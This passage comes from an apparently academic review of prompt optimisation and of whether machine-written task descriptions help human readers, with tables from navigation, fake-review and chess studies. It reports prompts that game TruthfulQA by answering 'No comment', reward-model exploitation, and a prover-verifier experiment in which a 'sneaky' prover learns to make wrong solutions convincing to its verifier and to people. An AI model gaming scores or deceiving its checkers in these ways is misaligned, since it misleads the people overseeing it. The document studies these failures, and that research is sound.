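The first term, $g(I)$, is how well instruction $I$ conveys the task to readers in general. The second, $h_E(I)$, is how much executor $E$'s own associations raise or lower the score, and $\varepsilon$ is luck with the test questions. The search uses only the total. If the three terms vary independently and by similar amounts across the candidates, each will account for roughly a third of the winner's lead.

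Luck alone can produce a convincing winner. Suppose that 50 instructions are equally good, with a true accuracy of 0.60, and that each one gets 50 questions. The standard error of a score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times 0.40}{50}}\approx 0.069$$

The highest of 50 independent scores lies about 2.25 standard errors above the true value on average, so the winner will appear to score about 0.76. In practice, all the candidates are tested on the same questions, so their scores rise and fall together, which reduces the inflation. Testing the winner on new questions removes the inflation but not $h_E$, because the same executor answers them.

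Some of the winning instructions in the 2022 study may have suited the particular conditions under which they were chosen. The researchers chose instructions by how well InstructGPT did without worked examples, then added examples to the prompt. On three tasks (rhymes, the larger animal and the second letter of a word), the examples made performance worse. Adding examples should not normally make a clear instruction less useful, and the researchers suspected that the chosen instructions had overfitted to the setting without examples. When they selected instructions with examples present instead, the results were similar or slightly better except for rhymes, which gives their suspicion only weak support.

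The search can also find instructions that exploit the scoring rule. The same researchers looked for instructions that would make InstructGPT answer more truthfully on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. Some of the instructions they found scored very high on truthfulness because they led the model to give answers such as "No comment", which are never false. A person could follow such an instruction and get the same high score, so a human executor wouldn't reveal this problem either. The researchers found it because they also measured how informative the answers were.

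More recent optimisers, such as *GFlowPO* and *BayesPO*, search in other ways but still judge a prompt by how a model performs with it.

Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, give the clearest examples of readable prompts that scored best but describe the wrong task. They had three open models optimise their own prompts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The best-known result is a *Star Trek*-style prompt that tells the model to plot a course through turbulence and begins the answer with a captain's log. Several others are ordinary sentences about other mathematics. The table compares accuracy on new questions with and without four of these prompts.

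| Model | Optimised instruction, in short | New questions | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Output "even" or "odd", depending on the sum of x and y | 100 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Llama2-13B | Solve 2x + 3 = 7 for x | 100 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama2-70B | Plot a course through the turbulence | 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Llama2-70B | Find the root of the sum of three squared coordinates | 10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

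An executor that obeyed the first instruction would answer "even" or "odd" to every problem and score zero, because the correct answers are numbers. Mistral-7B scored 0.39, so it must often have ignored the instruction. It could ignore the instruction because every prompt, with or without an optimised instruction, also contained four worked problems and a label identifying the input as school mathematics.

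The comparison also shows how little the instructions contributed. Battle and Gollapudi optimised twelve prompts, one for each combination of three models and four sample sizes. On new questions, three of the prompts did better than no instruction at all, three did equally well and six did worse. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The *Star Trek* prompt scored 0.66 on the questions used to optimise it but only 0.52 on the new ones, where the model scored 0.60 without it. That is a difference of four questions out of 50, so the prompt may well have been harmless, but there is no good evidence that it made the model better at mathematics. Battle and Gollapudi judged optimised prompts more favourably because they compared them with hand-written ones using averages that included the optimisation questions.

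A search has little chance of finding a correct description when the executor hardly responds to instructions. Battle and Gollapudi also tried 60 hand-made combinations of phrases such as "You are an expert mathematician" and "This will be fun!". On 100 questions with step-by-step reasoning, Mistral-7B scored between 0.35 and 0.44 with every combination. When scores are this close, their order is mostly noise, and a sentence about odd and even numbers can rank first as easily as a correct one.

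### Loose instructions and tolerant readers

Some scores of this kind are deserved, because people often fill gaps in instructions too. An office worker told to "add an s" to a list of nouns will probably write "boxes", and the people who built grids from written instructions knew that a shape should stop when it bumps into another. If a description only has to tell a competent reader which task to do, "Add 's' to the end of each word" is good enough, and a model that answers "lives" has interpreted it well.

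This defence works only if the words direct the reader to the task. "The friend wrote the following output:" gives even a generous reader no reason to use the passive. It is also uncertain how tolerant people are, since most participants in the experiment by Webson and colleagues took misleading instructions literally. However, that experiment did not test instructions that were nearly right, which people seem most likely to tolerate.

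Tolerance can also lower the score of an accurate description. Suppose the examples came from a crude program that adds an "s" to everything, so "box" becomes "boxs". The instruction to add an "s" is right, but a tolerant executor will write "boxes", which will be marked wrong. If an executor corrects what it reads, loose descriptions of common tasks will tend to score higher than exact descriptions of unusual ones.

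This doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants correct plurals. But someone who wants to know whether a model has inferred "form the plural" or "add an s" can't find out from a tolerant executor, because it gives the same outputs for both.

### Controls

Comparing scores with and without the description shows when the executor ignores it, as with the prompt about odd and even numbers. But "Add 's'" would probably pass this check, because a model that sees only the word "life" has little reason to answer "lives". For "The friend wrote the following output:", the baseline should be another irrelevant sentence of the same form, such as "The friend wrote the following sentence:". If that sentence also produces passives, the meaning of the original can't be the cause.

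Inputs on which the literal and intended readings differ show how the executor interpreted the description. For plurals, these would be nouns such as "box", "life", "child" and "sheep". An executor that follows the description literally scores zero on them, while one that infers the intended meaning scores close to 1. This check also needs the no-description baseline, because an executor that ignores the description and does the familiar task gives the intended answers too.

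Neither control settles the case of "lack". The word clearly changes the length of the answers, so its lift is large. No input lets us compare a literal reading with the intended one, because "a lack answer" has no agreed literal meaning.

The remaining option is to try the description on a model from a different family. If an instruction scored well because of one executor's quirks, its score should fall with another. This would work for many optimised prompts, but it can fail for "lack", because Gemini-2.5-Flash responded to the word even more strongly than Gemma did. A researcher who used Gemini as the second executor would have concluded that "lack" is a good word for brevity. Google makes both models, and they may have learned from similar data, so a model from another company would be a more independent check. But if that model also gave shorter answers, it would show only that the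 association is common among models. Some garbled strings also work on several companies' models.

To find out whether people share the association, researchers would have to ask one group for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions and another group for "a record answer", then compare how much each group writes.

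## Do machine-written descriptions help the people who act on them?

Prompt researchers seldom ask people to carry out what a model has written, but other researchers have asked people to follow model-written directions through buildings, hints for spotting fake reviews and rules about when to trust an AI system. Most of these texts are not strictly task descriptions. Directions, for example, cover a single route, whereas an induced instruction has to work on new inputs. But in each case researchers measured how well people did when they acted on the text.

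### Directions through a building

An early large test was the GIVE challenge, first run in 2008–09, in which research teams wrote programs that guided a player through a treasure hunt in a virtual 3D world. Players took part over the internet, and the first round collected 1,143 games for five programs. *The First Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments* compared the online results with a laboratory experiment to check the method. The programs gave their instructions during the game, so unlike a fixed description, they could correct a player who went the wrong way.

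In *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021) asked people to follow fixed directions written by two neural networks, Speaker-Follower and EnvDrop. The networks had written the directions from linked panoramic photographs of routes through buildings. Developers had already improved navigation agents (models that follow directions) by using such directions as extra training data, but no one had checked whether people could follow them.

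For comparison, a program called Crafty filled in templates using a list of the objects that were really there, and people wrote new directions for 340 of the routes. The researchers also made three damaged versions of the human directions. One swapped direction words such as "left" and "right", one swapped objects, and one dropped, repeated or reordered steps. Three people attempted each set of directions, and 37 people made nearly 12,000 attempts in total. The table covers the 340 routes. Its rating shows how followers scored the directions for mistakes, from 1 (far too many) to 5 (none).

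| Source of the directions | Average words | Reached the goal (%) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54 | 75.1 | 4.25 |
| People, steps damaged | 52 | 62.6 | 3.85 |
| People, directions swapped | 55 | 58.9 | 3.67 |
| People, objects swapped | 55 | 51.3 | 3.33 |
| EnvDrop | 22 | 47.7 | 3.83 |
| Crafty (templates) | 71 | 43.6 | 3.48 |
| Speaker-Follower | 25 | 42.3 | 3.64 |

The networks' directions did worse than human directions with deliberate errors. EnvDrop's lead of about four points over the templates is within the margin of error for roughly 1,000 attempts each. The networks' directions may have done worse because they were short, but length alone doesn't help, since Crafty's directions were the longest of all.

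The study had no baseline in which people looked for the goal without directions, so how much the directions helped is unknown. The human-written directions probably helped a lot, because a person who doesn't know where to stop would seldom stop in the right place.

When the damaged instructions had swapped objects, about half of the attempts still succeeded, though followers took longer and looked around more than with the intact text. People can evidently work around some mistakes, but the mistakes in the damaged versions still lowered success by 12 to 24 points.

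Wang, Montgomery and colleagues (2021), in *Less is More*, note that the networks' directions had the right style but often mentioned objects that weren't there and confused left with right. They attributed these errors to the input, because the networks received complete panoramas, while people who describe a route look at less than 30% of their surroundings and mention only some of what they see. Their system, Marky-mT5, first picks out landmarks that a person might mention and then writes directions from those, such as "Turn right and walk towards the sofa."

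People reached the goal 71% of the time with Marky-mT5's directions, compared with 75% for human directions and 42% for the best earlier network. With directions from a version of the system that received complete panoramas, they reached it 58% of the time. On a second dataset with longer and more varied routes, the gap between the system and humans was wider, with success rates of 62% for the system's directions and 78% for human ones. Human directions worked at least as well there as on the shorter routes, so harder routes can't fully explain the system's lower score.

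### Ratings by the same followers

The followers in Zhao's study both attempted the routes and rated the directions, so the two measures can be compared. In five of the 21 possible pairs among the table's seven sources, the source with the better rating had the lower success rate. For example, EnvDrop's text was rated 3.83 and the human text with swapped objects 3.33, but more people reached the goal with the human text. A likely reason is that followers can notice that a sofa is missing and work around the mistake, while short, vague directions contain little that looks wrong.

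Ratings are even weaker evidence when the raters already know the route. In *Language-Conditioned World Modeling for Visual Navigation* (2026), evaluators watched a video of each route with a map beside it, then rated the generated directions on accuracy and style. The average over 640 samples was 5.2 out of 6, where 6 meant the text could pass for an expert's. The evaluators did not have to find their way using the directions, and someone who has just watched the camera turn at the second door may not notice that the directions don't say which door to take.

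### Hints for spotting fakes

In *Literature Meets Data* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), language models wrote hypotheses about what distinguishes fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, and machine-written stories from human ones. These hypotheses are the text closest to an induced instruction. One was that people write stories in a more conversational tone and machines in a more formal one.

The models wrote the hypotheses from labelled examples and, in some versions of the method, from summaries of research papers as well. A model then used each hypothesis $h$ to label further examples, and the hypothesis earned a reward of

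$$r(h) = \mathrm{Acc}(h) + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_h}}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}(h)$ is the share of examples the model labelled correctly using hypothesis $h$, $n_h$ is the number of examples $h$ had been tried on, $t$ is the current step and $\alpha$ is a constant. The second term favours hypotheses with few trials, so that an unlucky start doesn't eliminate a good hypothesis. Examples that several of the best hypotheses got wrong went into a pool, which the model used to write new hypotheses. The 20 best hypotheses remained at the end.

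This search selects text for its effect on a model, so it could have produced hypotheses that only a model can use. To test this, Liu and colleagues recruited 60 people online and randomly assigned them to work with or without three of the hypotheses. Each person judged 14 texts and earned ten cents for every correct answer. The researchers picked the three hypotheses whose removal lowered the model's accuracy most, though they also used their own judgement.

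The table compares the accuracy of people and two models, in per cent. The models' scores without hypotheses come from prompts that explained the task but gave no examples.

| Task | Executor | Without hypotheses | With hypotheses | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | People | 57.14 | 64.58 | 7.44 |
| Fake reviews | GPT-4o-mini | 55.47 | 77.78 | 22.31 |
| Fake reviews | Llama-3.1-70B | 62.87 | 73.72 | 10.85 |
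| Machine-written stories | People | 58.86 | 73.05 | 14.19 |
| Machine-written stories | GPT-4o-mini | 56.33 | 69.22 | 12.89 |
| Machine-written stories | Llama-3.1-70B | 63.00 | 78.67 | 15.67 |

On stories, people gained about as much as the models did. They gained less on reviews, but the conditions favoured the models. A model could choose the relevant hypotheses for each text from up to 20, while people had three. The models' scores are also the best of three versions of the method, which inflates them slightly.

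The gains for people are statistically significant (p = 0.01 for stories and 0.04 for reviews), though the result for reviews is close to the usual limit of 0.05. The control group had no text, so the gains might come partly from more careful reading, which even irrelevant hints could have prompted. Participants reported using at least one hypothesis for more than 90% of their judgements, and all of them called the hypotheses helpful, but people may credit advice that made no difference.

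Still, this is the best evidence here that text selected by testing it on a model can help people. The case was favourable, though, because a hint about conversational tone uses everyday words with their usual meanings, and people without help did only slightly better than chance.

### Rules about when to trust an AI

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used machine-written rules to tell people when to rely on an AI system's advice and when to ignore it. The algorithm uses records of people working with and without the system to look for groups of similar examples where people rely on it too much or too little.

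Each group has an exact numerical definition. The algorithm turns an example into a list of numbers $e$, adds the system's advice $a$, and counts the example as a member if

$$\lVert w \circ ((e,a) - c)\rVert_2 < \gamma$$

where $c$ is the centre of the group, $\gamma$ is its radius and $w$ gives some of the numbers more weight than others. People can't apply this formula, so a language model describes the group in words. A search then looks for counterexamples inside and outside the group, and the language model revises its wording. This is a rough machine check of the description, but it doesn't test whether a model would make better decisions with the rules.

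The algorithm chooses groups by how many errors people would avoid if they followed the rule perfectly. In practice they may not, and the user studies gave mixed results. When people looked for traffic lights in noisy images, teaching them the rules beforehand raised the combined accuracy of person and AI by 5.2% compared with no teaching. Teaching had no effect on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many school and university subjects. On these questions, showing people only a recommendation to use or ignore the AI's answer made them less accurate.

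That last result is more surprising, because the recommendations come from the numerical definitions and don't depend on anyone understanding a description, so clearer wording would not have fixed them. The benefit on traffic lights is also hard to attribute to the wording alone, since it came from the teaching as a whole.

An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues gave them some reason to have a model write the rules. Participants in that study wrote their own descriptions of where a simulated AI system went wrong, and only half got them right. Those who did performed significantly better afterwards. This suggests that an accurate description helps its reader, though the participants who found the pattern may simply have been more able.

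### Chess ideas without words

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people concepts from AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any person by playing against itself. Each concept was a direction in the program's internal activity. The researchers taught it without descriptions, using positions in which the concept influenced AlphaZero's choice of move.

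The 2025 journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, reports results for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first attempted four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, without labels or explanations, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it.

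| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because if each concept counts as one observation, eight rises and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles imply at least 0.32. With a standard error of 0.32, the average gain would still be about 2.7 standard errors above zero, so the improvement is probably not luck.

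The cause is less clear because the researchers describe no control group for the grandmasters. They acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's play may have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves in general, but think players this strong are less likely to be affected in that way.

The researchers did use a control when they taught the concepts to a machine. Before testing people, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves and trained it on positions for one concept. It improved more on new positions for that concept than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Giving some grandmasters random positions would have separated the two explanations in the same way, but that is difficult with so few players at this level.

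Every concept the grandmasters saw had already passed the test on a machine, so the study can't show whether people would also fail to learn the concepts that a machine fails to learn. It also used only four new puzzles per concept, which is too few to rank the concepts by how well people learned them.

The researchers later wrote that one concept "seems to exploit tactical motifs that leverage the opponent's weaknesses", along with other strategic aims, and warned that this description might not capture its depth. A strong player could hardly choose a move from that sentence, but one grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying examples of the concept and two of four afterwards. So people may still be able to learn an idea in another way when a written description of it fails.

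### Whether people and models prefer the same text

Text that helps people is not necessarily the text that a model would have picked out. To compare the two choices, several descriptions have to go to both kinds of executor. Zhao and colleagues did this by having trained navigation agents follow the directions that people had followed. They compared the results with Kendall's $\tau$, which, leaving ties aside, is

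$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that both measures put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

For individual directions, $\tau$ between the average score of three agents and people's success was 0.20 to 0.24. This means the two ranked roughly 61% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement is noise, since only three people attempted each set of directions.

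Averaging over many directions should remove most of this noise, but the agents did not rank the sources reliably either. Across nine sets (the seven in the table and the two networks' directions for unfamiliar buildings), the interval for $\tau$ ran from −0.33 to 0.39. A developer who used the agents' scores to choose between two generators could easily pick the one that people find harder to follow. However, the agents had learned from one style of directions and had not seen templates or damaged sentences, so agents with broader training might agree with people more often.

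Comparing the wording with human directions mostly worked no better. Four standard measures of text overlap were almost unrelated to people's success in following individual directions. A fifth, SPICE, which is based on the objects and relations a text mentions, was the most useful for ranking sources of directions but didn't help with judging individual ones.

For hypotheses about fake reviews, the available comparison is between people's ratings, from 1 to 5, and models' accuracy, in per cent. Liu and colleagues asked 30 people with graduate degrees in social science to rate the output of HypoRefine, one of their own methods, and of two commercial tools, NotebookLM and HyperWrite.

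| Source | Clarity | Plausibility | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypoRefine | 4.22 | 4.21 | 77.78 | 72.16 |
| NotebookLM | 3.71 | 3.65 | 53.03 | 57.81 |
| HyperWrite | 3.08 | 3.32 | 61.63 | 58.62 |

HypoRefine came first in both people's ratings and the models' accuracy. People preferred NotebookLM to HyperWrite, but GPT-4o-mini scored higher with HyperWrite's hypotheses, and slightly lower with NotebookLM's than with none. Llama scored almost the same with either tool. A few irrelevant hypotheses may lower a model's accuracy more than an average rating. Or people, too, might have done better with HyperWrite's hypotheses, since their opinions of directions did not perfectly predict their success.

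Models can differ from one another just as much. On one set of stories, Llama scored 81.33% with hypotheses it had written, while GPT-4o-mini scored 57.00% with the same hypotheses. Liu and colleagues suggest that models are better at detecting their own writing. A difference between people and a single model may therefore be specific to that model.

Annotation guidelines would suit a direct test, because people and models already do the same labelling work. A model could write several versions of the guidelines, and each version could go to a different group of people and to several models, all labelling the same items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 65% and 73% accuracy, each version would need about 520 independent human judgements, or 38 people labelling 14 items each. The real number would be somewhat higher, because one person's answers are not independent of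 each other.

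## Can a model stand in for human readers?

Comparing two sets of annotation guidelines can take more than a thousand human judgements, and other tests take far more. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) deals with short descriptions of what a single neuron in an image model responds to. Having three people check one description against 50,000 images costs roughly $600, and checking a few thousand neurons could cost $1 million. Researchers therefore often use a model as a stand-in reader, assuming that it reads as people would.

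### What the stand-in has to get right

If a model is used to replace individual human answers, it has to give the answers people would give, including their mistakes. If researchers only want to choose between descriptions, the model has to rank them as people would. If a program then selects or rewrites descriptions to raise the model's score, the model's ranking also has to match people's on the new descriptions, which may look nothing like the ones used to check the agreement.

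A model can agree with people on most single answers and still rank the task descriptions in a different order. In this invented example, people and a model use two descriptions to answer 100 yes-or-no questions.

| Outcome | Description A | Description B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 |
| Only people right | 20 | 0 |
| Only the model right | 0 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 20 |
| People's score | 80 | 60 |
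| Model's score | 60 | 80 |

People and the model give the same answer to 80 of the 100 questions with either description. But people score 20 points higher with A than with B, while the model scores 20 points lower.

If a model and a human reader agree on a share $a$ of the answers for each description, their scores for it can differ by at most $1-a$, and their gaps between two descriptions can differ by up to $2(1-a)$. At 80% agreement, a description that scores higher with the model is guaranteed to score higher with the human only if its lead is more than 40 points, and few competing descriptions are that far apart. At 95% agreement, a lead of more than 10 points is enough.

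Disagreement between the model and human readers on single answers is less harmful when it is random, because it averages out over many questions. The ranking of descriptions goes wrong when the disagreements favour one of them, as they do in the table. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, navigation agents ranked sources of directions unreliably even when their results were averaged.

### The first comparisons

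In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe when a neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, becomes active. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, used only the description to predict the neuron's activity on each token of a text. The description's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in a set of class notes titled *Automated Interpretability*, report that larger simulators did better but still fell short of people, and that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions. The preference check addressed the worry that a description might help a model predict activity but make no sense to a person, though it doesn't show that people could use the descriptions they preferred.

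Some weaknesses of this test would remain if humans were the simulators. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a neuron that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator that reads the description "the word stop" will mark every "stop" and can still reach a high correlation. A person with that description would do the same, so the problem is in the score.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) compared people and models more directly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered questions and explained their answers, and readers then inferred how the model would answer related questions. In one case, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly was not hard to find.

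The readers were crowd workers who had passed a qualification test, and three of them answered each question. They were told to judge what followed logically from the explanation, using their own common sense where it gave no guidance, and they could answer that nothing followed. These rules left less room for personal interpretation than an open request to guess the model's answer. Even so, agreement between workers on general-knowledge questions, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.504. It was 0.486 between workers and GPT-4 and 0.339 between workers and GPT-3. On a second task, predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, kappa was 0.265 between workers, 0.296 between workers and GPT-4, and 0.058 between workers and GPT-3.

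Chen and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could approximate human readers, and used it in place of people on the second task. But a model that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other may be no closer to the majority's answer than one ordinary person is. Suppose each person independently gives the majority's answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time. Two people will then agree 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), while a reader who always gave the majority's answer would agree with each of them 80% of the time. The model's errors may also be systematic, so they might not average out as people's do.

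### Side-by-side tests since 2025

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to news summaries and medical advice. Nobody can predict a whole summary word for word, so GPT-4 Turbo split each explanation into small points, such as "include the key event". Three students per task then checked whether each point applied to a new input and whether it appeared in the model's new output. GPT-4 Turbo did the same checks. The table shows its agreement with people beside the earlier results for GPT-4.

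| Material | Model | Kappa between people | Kappa between people and the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions | GPT-4 | 0.504 | 0.486 |
| Choice between two replies | GPT-4 | 0.265 | 0.296 |
| News summaries | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Medical advice | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The model's lead on news summaries comes largely from one pair of students, whose kappa was 0.35, against 0.57 and 0.71 for the other two pairs. On medical advice, all three pairs of students agreed well, with kappas of 0.73 to 0.76, but the model's agreement with one student was only 0.54. The task was also easier than prediction, because the students and the model could see the output and only had to look for a point in it. The model was less reliable at splitting up the explanations. It split 96% of the news explanations correctly, but only 57% of the medical ones. A person who replaced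 the model only at the checking stage would still have been working from the incorrectly split explanations.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports the most discouraging result. Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and 63.4% with it. With 700 answers in each condition, the two-point gain could easily be chance, but a true gain of more than about seven points is unlikely. Two model judges gained far more from explanations on average, about 15 points for the stronger judge and 30 for the weaker. On the questions that people answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, while random guesses would match about half the time.

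The judges' gains are not fully comparable with the volunteers' gain because they also cover explanations by two other models. The judges could also apparently decline to answer, whereas the volunteers had to guess. On one type of question, the weaker judge scored 0.405 without explanations, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which suggests that declined questions counted as wrong. Explanations may have raised its score partly by making it willing to answer. Even with these differences, a researcher who had tested only the judges would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped people.

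Hong and Roth justified using a model judge by citing three earlier works in which models approximated human judgements. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* cites the same works for its own model predictor. Such general findings evidently don't show that a model will predict as people do on a particular task.

Agreement among models doesn't show that a model can stand in for human readers. Poché and colleagues found that three of their simulators gave the same prediction about 85% of the time, probably because all three tended to solve the classification task themselves. That figure doesn't measure how well the simulators agree with people.

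These comparisons concern human simulatability, and none of them had people and models carry out the same task description on new inputs. A model may stand in for people better at execution, since most people and most capable models will do the same thing with "Write the plural form of the word". But the evidence from prediction tasks can't establish that.

### Training a model to be readable

A model standing in for human readers faces a harder test when another model is trained to score well on its judgments. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. When they trained a model only to reach correct answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct, became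 slower and less accurate.

The researchers then added a small model, the verifier, to stand in for those contractors. The large model acted as either a helpful prover or a sneaky prover, depending on its prompt. It earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role.

Training alternated between the two models. In each round, the verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trained against that verifier. If $V'(z)$ is the verifier's score for solution $z$ minus the average score for the same problem and role, the reward was

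$$R(z) = \begin{cases} s\,V'(z) & \text{if } V'(z) > 0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is 1 if the solution's correctness suits the role and −1 if it doesn't. A helpful prover therefore lost points for a convincing mistake, and a sneaky one lost points for a convincing correct solution. The sneaky solutions exposed weaknesses in the verifier, which it could learn to correct in the next round.

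Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end of training, these solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's, and far more of them were correct. However, a prover trained only for correctness solved more problems than the helpful prover did.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for the contractors to spot, which also suggests that the verifier and people were sensitive to similar things. But that result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

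In a variant without roles, the prover's reward depended only on the verifier's score, not on whether the solution was correct. The verifiers became somewhat harder to fool over the rounds, but the contractors' accuracy did not change significantly. These human data also come from a flawed pilot, so they are weak evidence that the method fails.

Prompt optimisers resemble this variant because they reward a description only for its score with a model. A method closer to the successful one would need a way to recognise wrong descriptions that score well, so that the stand-in could learn to reject them. For the mathematics problems, a program could compare final answers. Task descriptions seldom allow such a check, except for artificial rules like those of Liu, Wan and Liu, and using the stand-in's own execution accuracy would make the test circular.

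The contractors judged whether an argument was correct, whereas someone who reads a task description has to apply it to cases the writer may not have foreseen. All the problems came from one dataset with fairly standard solutions, and the prover had already learned from human-written mathematics. The experiment makes it plausible that a small model could help keep descriptions readable, but showing that this works would take a new experiment with human executors.

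### How a stand-in goes wrong

A model may know more than the people it replaces, and so may not need the description. Poché and colleagues had simulators predict how a classifier would sort short biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation linked "dentist" to terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against it. The average score was 0.712 with either explanation, presumably because the simulator already knew what dentists do. People might also ignore such explanations, but they would find that harder in a specialised field they had never studied.

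Hiding the class names prevents the simulator from using this knowledge directly, but creates another problem. When Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", the best explanation only revealed which name belonged to which label and contained no information about how the classifier worked.

A model reader may also share habits with the model that wrote the description. Limpijankit and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write explanations, split them into points and check the results, so any peculiarity of that model could affect all three steps. Sharing a model doesn't always distort a comparison. When GPT-4 acted as the reader for Chen and colleagues, its own explanations scored 6.5 points higher on precision than the older model's, but human readers on the other task also favoured GPT-4's explanations, by 5.5 points. Using a reader from another model family reduces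 the risk but doesn't remove it, since the word "lack" made both Gemma and Gemini write shorter answers.

Length and tedium affect people in ways a model's score may not reflect. A contractor with 45 seconds may not finish a solution that works through the same problem several times, but a model can read all of it without getting bored. Models also make errors in long procedures, but not necessarily in the same places as a tired person. Recording how long people take, as Kirchner and colleagues did, reveals extra effort that may not show up in accuracy alone.

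### Weaker models

If the stand-in has too much knowledge, a weaker model might seem closer to a human reader. The experiment with provers gives this idea some support. Verifiers worked well when they had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the verifier was as large as the prover, solutions were often correct but hard for people to judge. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions were both weak and hard to read. The researchers could not rule out that poor settings caused the failures at either extreme.

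Those verifiers had also trained on the task. Weak models without such training have been worse stand-ins. GPT-3 agreed with people less than GPT-4 did, and Hong and Roth's weaker judge overstated the value of explanations by more than their stronger one did. A weak model lacks some of the knowledge that would make it too capable to stand in for a human reader, but it may also misunderstand sentences that any adult can follow.

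The choice of model can reverse the result. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour, using five simulators from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The trained explanations helped weak simulators predict the models' behaviour but made strong simulators worse at it. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, which misled the simulators. The comparison included no human readers, so we can't tell which simulators people would have resembled.

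### Models fitted to human answers

Another remedy is to train the stand-in on answers that people gave when they followed descriptions, so that it also learns to make the same mistakes. None of the studies here tried this. Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier on whether solutions were correct, not on what the contractors thought of them.

The closest precedent is the reward model, which developers train on human preferences and then use to train a language model. Kirchner and colleagues note that the language model can easily learn to exploit the reward model's errors. A model reader fitted to human answers would probably have the same weakness, because its data would cover how people handle ordinary descriptions but not the odd ones that an optimiser finds. Testing it on new answers to familiar descriptions would not reveal this weakness, so the test must include new descriptions,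 some of them optimised.

The human data should also record what people do with a description, not how much they like it. Chen and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.01 between how plausible people found an explanation and how well it predicted the model's answers. A stand-in that had learned to reproduce those plausibility ratings would have been almost useless for finding explanations that help people predict the model's answers.

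### Periodic human samples

Researchers can also keep the stand-in and have people answer a sample of the same questions. A simple estimate of people's accuracy is then

$$\hat{A}_H = \bar{M} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(H_i - M_i)$$

where $\bar{M}$ is the stand-in's average score on all the questions. $H_i$ and $M_i$ are 1 if people and the stand-in, respectively, got question $i$ of the sample right, and 0 otherwise. The second term corrects the stand-in's average by the difference between the two readers.

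How many human answers this saves depends on how often the stand-in agrees with people. Suppose that people and the stand-in are each right 60% of the time, and that the stand-in has answered enough questions for its average to be almost exact. A human answer then has a variance of 0.24. At 80% agreement on yes-or-no questions, the difference $H_i - M_i$ has a variance of 0.20, so the method saves only about a sixth of the human answers, though giving the stand-in less weight raises this to about a third. At 95% agreement, it saves about four fifths. At the 60% agreement that Hong and Roth measured, the difference has a variance of 0.40, so the unweighted estimate is worse than using the human answers alone.

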